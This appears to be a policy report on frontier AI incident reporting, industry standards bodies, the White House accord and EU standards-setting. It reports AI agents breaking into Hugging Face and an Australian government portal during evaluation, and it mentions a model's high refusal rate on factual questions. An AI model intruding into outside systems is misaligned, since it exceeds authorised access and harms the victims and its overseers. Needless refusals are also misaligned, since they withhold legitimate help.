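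The number of members is a poor measure of sharing, because a firm gains most by reading other firms' warnings and sending none. The centres rarely publish how many members contribute, but there is some evidence from a federal exchange that automates the same kind of sharing. Nextgov reported in 2018 that only six organisations outside the federal government were sending it data, although many more were receiving it. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the volume of shared data had fallen by more than 90% between 2020 and 2022, partly because a major contributor had stopped sending it. If SAFE publishes only how many members it has, outsiders will not be able to tell whether it has the same problem.

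The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields firms from lawsuits over sharing details of cyber threats, provided they share them in the way it prescribes. It also exempts what they give the government from public-records requests and limits how regulators can use it. Congress let the law lapse on 30 September 2025, revived it in November until the end of January 2026, and then extended it to 30 September 2026. Sharing after that date is protected only if Congress has renewed the law again. Even then, the protection would be narrow for AI developers. It covers the sharing but not the conduct that the shared information reveals, so a developer could still be sued over an intrusion by its AI agents.

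Linford (2026) reports in *Google cuts patch secrecy as AI outpaces old fix deadlines* that a White House panel recommended a broader incentive, a year of liability relief for companies that voluntarily report cybersecurity problems in good faith.

### Who knew about the Hugging Face break-in, and when

The main dates come from *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August 2026, and from the press coverage around it.

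- **11–13 July:** OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face during an evaluation.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the attack.
- **20 July:** OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them. By the end of the month it has said so publicly.
- **Early August:** OpenAI brings in CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research to check its findings.
- **August:** A wider review of past activity turns up another breach. In June an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government portal for health statistics.
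- **26 August:** OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish their reports on Hugging Face.
- **10 September:** OpenAI tells the Australian government about the June breach, in an email to a public mailbox.
- **September:** Californian officials say that the Hugging Face incident fell below the state's threshold for a mandatory report. OpenAI has by now notified the European authorities. Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*.
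- **16 November:** California sues OpenAI, and Linford (2026), in *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court*, reports that the Hugging Face break-in is among the incidents in the case.

The victim disclosed the attack four days before the developer identified its own agents as the likely cause. The outside reviewers had no legal power to demand evidence that OpenAI withheld.

The Australian breach took much longer to surface. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that the review covered 50 petabytes of data, with AI selecting material for people to examine. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, conceded that the company should have moved faster after it identified the breach in August. He said that OpenAI alerts an affected organisation immediately once it is "confident" that something has happened, but he gave no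 deadline. Under that policy, OpenAI decides when it is confident enough to send an alert. A deadline that runs from discovery would have shortened the delay between August and September, but not the weeks before anyone at OpenAI noticed the breach.

Other companies have been slow as well. Manifold Security, which sells protection for AI agents, examined 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* Only 24% of the incidents came with a full account of the root cause, and 12% with the exact model and version. Manifold has a commercial interest in the subject. Its list also leaves out undisclosed incidents, so the true record could well be worse.

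### What each system would have required

If OpenAI had belonged to SAFE, and the reporting deadlines had run from 20 July, its confidential report would have been due by 24 July and its preliminary public report by 19 August. Its July statement might have counted as the preliminary public report, depending on how much detail SAFE required. The full technical report came a week after the 19 August deadline.

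California's law requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency-services office within 15 days of discovering it, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These deadlines did not help in the Hugging Face case because the law defines such incidents mostly by physical injury or catastrophe, and nobody was hurt. The lessons developers most need from the event have little to do with whether anyone was injured.

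The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The accompanying code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach and up to 15 for some other harms. If the break-in counted as a serious incident, OpenAI's first report was due by 25 July.

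| System | Would OpenAI have had to report? | To whom, and how fast? | Who would have investigated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE draft | Yes, but only as a member | Hugging Face as soon as possible, SAFE within four business days | OpenAI, with SAFE analysing its report |
| California's law | No, according to state officials | For events that qualify, the emergency-services office within 15 days | The developer; the law requires no outside inquiry |
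| EU rules | Arguably, and it did notify | The AI Office, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | The developer; the rules require no independent inquiry |
| Aviation-style system | Yes, if the list of serious events included break-ins | A public investigator, immediately | The public investigator |

An aviation-style system would have made the most difference after the report arrived, because a public body would have examined the evidence under its own authority and told the whole industry what it found. A confidential channel like NASA's excludes accidents, so it would have helped little after the break-in. It might have helped beforehand, by giving an engineer who noticed agents testing their boundaries somewhere outside the company to report it. Its immunity would need redesigning, however, because it protects a pilot's licence and AI engineers have no licence to lose. Engineers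 would mainly need protection from their employers, while companies would need it from regulators and plaintiffs.

### GovAI's criticism

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from GovAI, an AI governance research centre, argues that present laws fail at two stages. Some serious events never reach an authority, as California's reading of the Hugging Face incident illustrates. When an authority does receive a report, as in Europe, neither it nor the developer has to arrange an independent investigation or share the lessons with other companies. GovAI points out that although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, government evaluators, the victims and the developers themselves.

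GovAI proposes extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to models in training, testing and internal use, and requiring independent investigation of the most serious cases. Developers would have to preserve specified data, make their agents easier to trace, and draw up repair plans that someone checks. In return, governments would test safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly.

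The second half of the criticism is hard to answer. The reviews that OpenAI commissioned found useful lessons, but GovAI notes that their limited scope left important questions open. Another developer might not commission any reviews. Traceability would also help with incidents that a reporting duty would miss, because a developer can report only what it knows its agents have done.

GovAI's proposal on near misses contradicts the Forum's advice, and aviation practice partly supports both. The Forum is right that a duty to report every anomaly would be unworkable, since a model's agents may push at a boundary many times a day during testing. American aviation leaves most near misses to voluntary reporting, but it requires reports of a short list of specific events even when nobody is injured. An AI law could do the same, with a list that might include any unauthorised entry into an outside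 system and any escape from a test environment. Such a rule would have covered the Hugging Face incident without requiring a judgement about catastrophic risk.

A safe harbour also has a drawback, because it could protect negligent companies as well as candid ones. Conditions like the FAA's could limit this problem. A developer could lose protection if it acted deliberately, reported late or had committed a similar violation in the past few years. Victims could keep their right to compensation.

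### Plans in Singapore and Australia

Governments outside the United States moved towards requiring companies to report incidents in the autumn. On 13 October Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said that Singapore and other countries had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately. Two days later Lehane said that OpenAI supported rules set by legislation or regulation and, eventually, international standards. He added that some governments want a thorough analysis, while others want a warning as soon as the company knows anything. SAFE's draft provides for both by asking for a quick confidential report first and a fuller account later.

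On 28 October Prime Minister Lawrence Wong went further and proposed an international pilot at an online leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Interested countries would agree on categories of incident and what information to collect, then test ways of exchanging it securely before considering anything larger. Wong cited aviation and wanted near misses included. He said most knowledge of frontier models' safety comes from their developers, but the businesses and governments that use the models also encounter failures. A scheme that accepted users' reports would give authorities a source that neither SAFE nor the developers could filter. The pilot would be voluntary, and its success would depend heavily on whether the United States, where most of the leading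 developers are based, took part.

On 10 November the Australian government said it would legally require frontier developers operating in the country to notify it rapidly of incidents, and that a new regulator would enforce this with "significant penalties". Developers would also have to allow independent evaluation of their models, according to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Piper Alderman. Also on 10 November, the government released 18 recommendations from its review of the health-statistics portal breach, all of which it accepted. They include considering time limits for reports of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents involving agents.

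One of them concerns "limited use" protection, which restricts how an authority may use a company's disclosure in enforcement against that company. This is narrower than the FAA's waiver, because the company can still face a penalty if the authority proves its case from other evidence. In October, a parliamentary committee recommended extending such protection to AI developers, but the November announcement does not mention it. The government also has not yet defined a frontier company or a notifiable incident, or decided how many hours or days "rapidly" means.

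## The standards authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

While Australia was preparing a public regulator for frontier AI, the American developers Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a private standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September 2026 that the companies wanted to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. The idea began two months earlier as a proposal for a body overseen by a federal regulator.

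### How the plan lost its public regulator

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published the original proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. He started from the claim that artificial general intelligence, a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, is probably only a few years away. He wanted a body like FINRA, the brokers' regulator that answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

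According to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), the leading laboratories would pay for the body, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would write testing protocols, use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier, and test those models itself, working with government agencies where national security was involved. It would also encourage companies to adopt strong cybersecurity, fund safety research, and publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities and test results.

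Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily. Once the tests had proved effective, submission could become compulsory for any model that a company wanted to distribute in the United States. Kahn writes that developers would submit models at least 30 days before release, whereas Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) gives the period as up to 30 days. Only the Axios version would allow a developer to submit its model two days before release.

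Hassabis told Axios that he hoped to have the body running before the end of the year, and his talks with the administration seemed to be going well. Three days after his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. The SEC would have overseen the new body. Kahn says that no other federal agency has explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory organisation. The SEC's role gave the plan a legal basis and a public agency to fall back on, but the SEC specialises in securities and would have had to learn how to judge tests of AI models.

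A draft executive order then stalled. Stan reports that it did not win enough support inside the administration. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese account of The Information's reporting, attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Both explanations could be true. According to 李, the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government went any further.

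OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body, and The Information published its report nine days later. As of early December, the public evidence for SAFA was still mainly OpenAI's confirmation and press reports based on unnamed sources. Those reports describe a working group that was still discussing what the body would do and who would lead it, so most of the design could change.

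According to 李, the people under discussion for chief executive or chair are Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state; and the investor David Friedberg. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) says that the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar, but that the working group had not contacted everyone on its list.

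The candidates for scientific adviser have more technical experience and closer ties to the companies. Beth Barnes founded METR, one of the groups that OpenAI brought in to check its account of the Hugging Face break-in. Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the Commerce Department's testing centre. Either could probably judge a safety test better than most officials. But Christiano would help set standards for a company to which he has a formal tie, and Barnes might advise a body that decides whether METR qualifies as an auditor. SAFA would need rules on when an adviser must stand aside.

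### Testing before release

李 reports that SAFA would support outside testing of models before deployment. This could mean publishing a protocol for others to follow or running a laboratory with its own staff and computers. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself.

The Commerce Department's centre, CAISSI (until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), already does some of this work. Some members of the working group doubt that it has the resources for increasingly complex tests and want SAFA to add more. CAISSI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The administration had earlier replaced its first choice for the job, Collin Burns, because he once worked for Anthropic.

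These are good reasons to want more testing capacity, but they don't show that developers should control it. Developers could instead pay a compulsory fee to CAISSI, as drug companies pay towards the review of their medicines. The case for a private body would then depend on whether it could hire people a government agency cannot. Hassabis argued that attracting the best specialists and paying for large-scale computing would require substantial funding, mostly from industry. A SAFA that ran its own tests would need a far larger budget than the Frontier Model Forum has.

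The companies and the government have also not settled how SAFA and CAISSI would divide the work. Under Hassabis's proposal, the private body would involve federal agencies in tests that touched on national security. This suggests one possible division, in which CAISSI would run the tests that require classified knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks and SAFA would run the rest. If both tested for the same dangers and disagreed, a developer could publicise the more favourable result unless someone had decided beforehand which one counted.

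A test shortly before public release may also come too late to prevent some accidents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own evaluation. SAFA would therefore have to examine models during training and internal use as well, which requires much deeper access to a company.

### Evaluators inside the company, and rivals as testers

Outside evaluators could get that access by working inside the developer. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving third-party evaluators permanent, employee-level access, whether or not its rivals did the same. OpenAI promised to match this. An embedded evaluator could follow a training run as it happened, read the logs of a failed experiment and ask an engineer why a safeguard had been switched off.

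One critic says OpenAI's November agreements with outside assessors fell short of employee-level access because none of the assessors could read internal messages. SAFA could set a minimum level of access that all its members must give evaluators, so that each evaluator would not have to negotiate alone with a company that might drop it. 李 does not specifically mention embedded evaluators in the list of four functions.

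Permanent access would also bring evaluators even closer to laboratory staff. Rotating the evaluators would reduce this risk, but each new one would need time to learn the company's systems.

Laboratories could also test one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings in August. Anthropic found that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, helped with simulated misuse more readily than its own models did. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in tests of factual accuracy, so they made fewer false statements but were less useful.

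Rivals have the necessary expertise and a commercial reason to find faults. They also have reasons to go easy on each other, since a company that writes a harsh report may get one in return. The 2025 exercise covered models that were already on the market, so the competitive stakes were lower. Before release, a developer would be showing its newest product to the company most able to copy it. SAFA could collect tests from all its members and run them itself, so that no company saw a competitor's unreleased model. That would be a strong reason for the working group to give SAFA a laboratory.

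### Rules for reporting incidents

SAFA would also write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. Its three founders do not belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, which drafted the SAFE incident exchange, so a SAFA rule might cover the companies that SAFE misses.

The published accounts leave out almost everything that determines whether such a rule works: the deadline, the definition of an incident, whether near misses would count, and who would receive the reports. If only SAFA received them, the arrangement would resemble the Forum's confidential channel. A rule that also required reports to victims, governments or the public could have shortened the weeks-long gap between OpenAI's discovery of the Australian breach and its email to the Australian government.

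SAFA would probably find incident sharing the easiest function to start, because it needs no laboratory and SAFA could adopt the deadlines in the SAFE draft. A common rule would also help the companies, which face different definitions in California and the European Union and will soon face another in Australia. But a private rule cannot excuse a developer from a legal duty, and a company that reported candidly to SAFA might create evidence for a regulator or a plaintiff. The founders would have to decide whether to accept that risk or ask legislators for protection.

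### Certifying auditors

The third reported task is to set up a system for certifying independent auditing organisations and individual auditors. At present anyone can claim to audit a frontier model. Amandeep Singh Gill, the United Nations envoy for digital technologies, called in October for certified auditors and for minimum testing standards comparable to those in accounting, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*. Certification could show customers and courts which auditors have the necessary skills, and could require auditors to disclose who pays them.

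Certifying auditors would also give SAFA power over its members' inspectors. An auditor that feared losing its certificate for being too strict would have a reason to soften its findings. This conflict of interest is less obvious than that of a developer paying its own auditor, but it could be more damaging because it would affect every auditor at once. A separate certification board without company representatives, and a public explanation for every refusal, would provide some protection. It is unclear from the accounts of SAFA whether the working group has considered either measure.

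According to 李, the authority would also work out how laboratories should carry out their existing voluntary safety commitments. This could be valuable because the companies' promises use vague terms, such as "significantly" in their biosafety thresholds. But the companies that made the promises would decide what they mean, so the promises could remain as weak as they are now.

### Who is covered, and what a breach would cost

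SAFA plans to write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. Meta and many developers of open models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) are not expected to be in the first round. The standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The working group had not settled who could join or on what terms.

A benchmark based on capability tracks the danger, but someone has to test a model to find out whether it needs testing. A threshold based on computing power, which Amodei has proposed for legislation, is easy to apply before training begins, but it can miss a capable model trained with relatively little computing power. The choice also affects competition. Kahn describes Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as almost equal to the best American models. Leaving such models out of a SAFA would create a large gap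 in its coverage, but including them would require some way to make a Chinese company cooperate.

Stan notes that SAFA's enforcement powers remain undefined. Under Hassabis's plan, failing a test might eventually have kept a model off the American market, but that would require legislation or a regulator. On its own, SAFA would have only the usual penalties of a private body, which are publicity, agreed fines and expulsion. Expelling one of its three founders might cost SAFA a third of its budget. Publicity is the more credible threat if SAFA's staff can publish without the members' consent.

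### Supporters and opponents

Hassabis's July proposal attracted support well beyond his own company. Kahn lists Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, Jack Dorsey of Block and Aaron Levie of Box. Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful", and Elon Musk thought it was a good starting point for discussion. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump who generally opposes regulating technology, preferred it to direct government regulation. His support helps explain why the White House considered the idea, but it suggests that some supporters value self-regulation because it keeps a stronger regulator away. Most of the proposal's supporters endorsed a design with federal oversight, which SAFA lacks.

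Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination. According to ETV Bharat, Meta thinks no private or public entity should govern AI and each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. Huang's reported objections are mainly to the warnings behind the proposal. He said in September that the idea of AI destroying humanity "is not grounded on science". Meta and Nvidia both have commercial reasons to resist, since Meta would face new obligations and slower releases might affect the developers who buy Nvidia's chips. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also have a commercial interest, because complying with familiar rules that they wrote themselves would cost them less than it would cost a newcomer.

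The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, as accusing the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He said he accepted the need for guardrails and that the dispute was over who writes them. Gomez competes with all three companies, but people in the industry have also raised the concern that SAFA might exclude open-model developers from writing rules that later bind them. Hassabis wanted such developers to have seats on the board, but it is unclear whether the companies have kept that idea.

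Open models also pose a difficulty for any standards body, because a company can withdraw a closed model after discovering a dangerous ability, but nobody can recall an open model that thousands of people have downloaded. This is a reason to test open models more carefully before release, and so to involve their developers from the start.

Carmi Levy, an independent technology analyst, called Hassabis's proposal a "self-serving roadmap" for an industry that would race ahead regardless of the harm. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner said that most technology vendors cannot regulate themselves. Bill Gates and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg have also criticised industry self-policing, and in September more than 20 countries and the European Union called for binding government oversight to replace it. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum said that companies and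 policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding yet another organisation.

Although Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now leads the safety research organisation LawZero, understood the practical case for starting voluntarily, he wanted independent audits of whether companies had met the standards and a precise plan for making the system mandatory. Hassabis had at least described a mandatory stage, but SAFA has no obvious way to reach one without a government partner.

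### The White House accord

On 29 September, five days after The Information's report, President Trump and representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI). The accord starts from Zuckerberg's principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Zuckerberg called the accord a significant positive step. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices, which is closer to what Hassabis wanted.

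Each company promised four layers of control. On 3 December officials met company representatives, including one from SpaceX for xAI, and set dates for the layers. The news service CNA quotes the White House statement.

| Layer | What the company promised | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) and stop them from hacking other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
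| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | To assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | To oversee the other layers and receive their reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

The dates make the accord easier to check, because by February outsiders can ask each company whether it has an auditor and whether its board committee has met. But most of the milestones concern setting up arrangements rather than using them, and a company could meet them all before an auditor had examined any model. CNA mentions no duty to publish the auditor's findings, and the statement requires the companies only to "aim" to hold the committee meeting on time.

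Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document establishes no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and agree on the scope of the work, which creates the same conflict of interest as in credit ratings. SAFA's certificates might help, but the companies have to hire auditors by the end of December, and SAFA may not exist by then. If it launches in 2027, it will have to certify auditors its founders have already chosen or tell the founders to replace them.

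The board committee may prove the most useful layer. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is accurate, an internal team alone would not have been enough, since managers could ignore it. Under the accord, the team must also report to directors, who can overrule the managers. Much depends on how independent those directors are, which the accord leaves to the companies.

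The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* found that the agreement goes little further than what the companies had already promised. It might matter most for giving rivals some political cover to discuss safety together despite competition law. The agreement includes xAI, which is not in the Frontier Model Forum, but Forum members Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it.

Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", and its text states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". For now it creates no new legal duty, as Mascellino (2026) confirms in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It may still have some indirect legal effect. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported that President Trump formed the force after the signing. The force's vice chair, Scott Kupor, says it will check how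 companies carry out the accord and work with the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the SEC under existing law, according to The News' *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*.

A company might face a deception case if it falsely told customers or investors that an auditor had approved its controls, but it would be harder to prosecute if it admitted that its controls were weak. Legal experts also warn that legislators wrote the laws on product liability and hacking without AI models in mind. Kupor, whose job includes checking the companies, came to government from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

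### Verifiers under state law

A legislature can stop developers from choosing their own auditors, or at least from deciding which auditors are approved. Usually a public agency licenses private verifiers, and developers choose and pay one of them. Unlike SAFA, the agency that can put a bad verifier out of business does not depend on developers for its income or its board.

California's SB 813 followed this design when Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025. In its early form, the state's attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models, and developers with a certificate would have been better protected against lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. The voluntary scheme that California enacted in September 2026 has a state agency designate the organisations instead. The 2025 draft of another bill, AB 1405, required AI auditors to enrol with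 a state agency before carrying out audits required by state law, and allowed the public to report misconduct.

Illinois's SB 315, by contrast, requires an annual audit but names no authority to approve the auditors, so developers will presumably choose and pay them. Illinois companies and officials may come to treat SAFA's certificate as proof of an auditor's competence simply because there is no other. A private body that developers control would then decide who may carry out a legally required audit, although no legislature had given it that task.

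| Arrangement | Who approves the verifier | Who pays | What the developer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFA, as reported | SAFA | Probably member companies | A common standard and some public credibility |
| White House accord | Nobody; each company chooses | The company | Credibility with the government and the public |
| California's SB 813, early form | The attorney general | Usually the developer | Protection in some lawsuits |
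| California's law of September 2026 | A state agency | Presumably the developer that opts in | At least the credibility of a state-designated verifier |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Nobody named | Presumably the developer | Compliance with a legal duty |

Protection from lawsuits is the most disputed of these rewards. Its defenders argue that careless developers will not join a voluntary scheme unless it offers them something valuable. The private-governance framework of 2025 proposed a similar exchange, in which certified developers would not be liable when customers misused their models. But the protection may make it harder for people injured by a certified model to get compensation, even if the verifier made a mistake. Developers would also look for the most lenient verifier, so the agency would have to monitor verifiers for leniency and be willing to revoke their licences. A legal presumption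 that the developer took reasonable care would be a compromise, because a victim could still try to prove otherwise.

A compulsory audit does not need this reward. In a June essay accompanying Anthropic's legislative proposal, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft. His plan would require outside audits of models above a threshold of computing power, covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Coin Insider. He argued that the government should block or reverse the release of a model that failed to meet high safety standards, but Anthropic's draft bill would allow this only when there is an imminent risk of a very large catastrophe. Even with that limit, a federal agency could stop a company that refused to cooperate, which neither SAFA nor the accord can do.

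## European AI standards written by private standards bodies

In the European Union, private organisations already write AI standards that carry legal weight, and a public authority decides whether to accept them. The EU's AI Act sets out, in general terms, duties for high-risk systems, meaning AI used where a failure could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights, as in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. Legislators left the technical detail to CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and electrotechnical standards, whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries.

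The EU has divided work this way since 1985 for products such as toys and medical devices, and American regulators have similarly relied on the oil industry's own drilling standards. But the AI Act is the first EU law to use such standards for fundamental rights, like protection from discrimination, according to *Bias baked in* (2025), a study by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying.

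### From request to legal effect

A standard needs five steps to acquire legal effect:

1. The European Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a formal request. Its first, in May 2023, covered ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity.
2. Experts in Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which the two bodies set up in 2021, write a draft. In its working groups they speak for themselves and their employers, not for their countries.
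3. The draft goes to public enquiry, when anyone may comment through a national standards body. The national bodies then vote, each taking its position from a "mirror committee" of its own members.
4. The Commission assesses the finished text against the Act and its own request.
5. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, the law presumes that a system that meets the standard also meets the requirements the standard covers.

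Firms may comply in some other way, but most will probably follow the standard because it is easier. For most high-risk systems, the firm also carries out its own conformity assessment, with no outside inspector.

Public oversight of these standards looks strong on paper, and SAFA would face no comparable check. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that the European Commission must monitor their drafting in detail. In February 2026, the Commission told an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers. The officials cannot dictate technical content, but the Commission can refuse to cite a standard and write "common specifications" instead. National governments and the European Parliament can object even after a standard is cited.

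The Commission has used its influence on at least one important point. Some participants wanted to base the European quality-management standard on an international one, ISO/IEC 42001, which a Microsoft employee had edited. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources described a "big push" for this from large American technology companies. The Commission found the ISO standard unsuitable because it treats risk mainly as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act is about risk to people. One expert feared the ISO definition would let firms weigh people's rights against their own profits. The dispute delayed work on the quality-management standard by more than a year.

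### Who takes part

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the experts in JTC 21, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's names or employers. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who described themselves as members. It added some people named in others' posts and a few from sources such as conference profiles, for a total of 143. It also counted the members of three national committees that publish their lists.

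| Committee | Who counted, and how | Industry | Academics | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | Corporate Europe Observatory, mainly from LinkedIn | 38% companies, 17% consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| JTC 21 | Its own task group on inclusiveness, by questionnaire | Less than half | Not reported separately | Not reported separately |
| France | Corporate Europe Observatory, from published information | More than half | 18% | 4% |
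| United Kingdom | Corporate Europe Observatory, from published information | More than half | About 20% | 2 of 89 members |
| Netherlands | Corporate Europe Observatory, from a published list | 30 of 52 members | Not given | Not given |

The LinkedIn count missed many of the experts, since the Commission put their number at more than 200 at the time. It may also overrepresent consultants, who look for clients on LinkedIn and may be keener than civil servants to advertise their membership. Corporate Europe Observatory, however, saw no reason to expect a bias in who reports their membership online.

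JTC 21's task group sent out the questionnaire in March 2025, and it produced a different result. According to the Commission, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. The results are on a platform that outsiders cannot access, and the Commission's summary gives no response rate. The two counts may also classify consultants differently. Corporate Europe Observatory groups them with companies because they don't have to say publicly whom they represent, while a self-employed consultant might tick "independent" on the questionnaire.

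CEN and CENELEC gave no membership figures in their reply, which the Commission attached to its answer to the Ombudsman. They cited their rule against circulating working documents outside the standards bodies and described the public enquiry as the stage open to everyone. They also said they had made unusual efforts to inform the public, including a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers.

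Even an accurate membership count would be a poor measure of influence. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people follow the work and at most five write the standards. A multinational can join the national body in each country where it has a branch. One expert recalled hearing people from seven countries voice similar opinions, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, although a delegation's leader must present the position its national committee has agreed.

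Much of this evidence comes from anonymous interviews by an organisation with strong views on corporate power. Other groups also have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on the risk-management and quality-management standards, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness.

### What it costs to attend

A small firm that wants to take part directly first pays a membership fee to its national standards body and then asks to join the national delegation. Experts typically pay for their own travel and hotels, but the time required is a larger burden. A trade-union representative said that following the meetings and gathering her members' comments was a full-time job, and an expert from a non-profit waited nine months to get access to the documents.

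The EU subsidises four organisations that represent groups with less money. On average, Small Business Standards receives €1.65 million a year, the consumer body ANEC €1.37 million, the environmental coalition ECOS €833,000 and the trade-union confederation €366,000. These grants cover standards work in every field, from batteries to toys, so only part of the money supports work on AI. A Commission evaluation found that the grants offset most of the organisations' costs. However, none of the four has a vote, and ECOS appears to monitor the AI work without joining the technical discussions.

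Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission to apply the rules for its own expert groups, which publish their membership and require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that a conflict-of-interest rule would exclude the AI companies whose expertise the committee needs. This is a reasonable objection to barring people with conflicts, but it does not justify keeping their employers' names secret. The Commission also worried about how disclosure would affect the business model of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed for more openness on 27 November 2026.

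### Late standards and postponed duties

The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, over a year before most duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply in August 2026. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline, and the Commission issued a revised request in June 2025. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives the new deadline as August 2025, while a working document from the Council of the EU gives August 2026. Most of the standards were still unfinished after August 2026.

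In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures to finish their AI standards by the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts already active in JTC 21, their joint AI committee, would complete six of the most delayed drafts before the working groups made final comments. If a draft passed its public enquiry, the national bodies would skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would deal with any comments in the next version of the standard.

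Both measures save time but disadvantage people outside the core group. The experts who were already active probably came disproportionately from organisations that could pay for their continued participation. Even if a consumer group found a serious flaw during the enquiry, the first version could still gain legal effect with the flaw in it.

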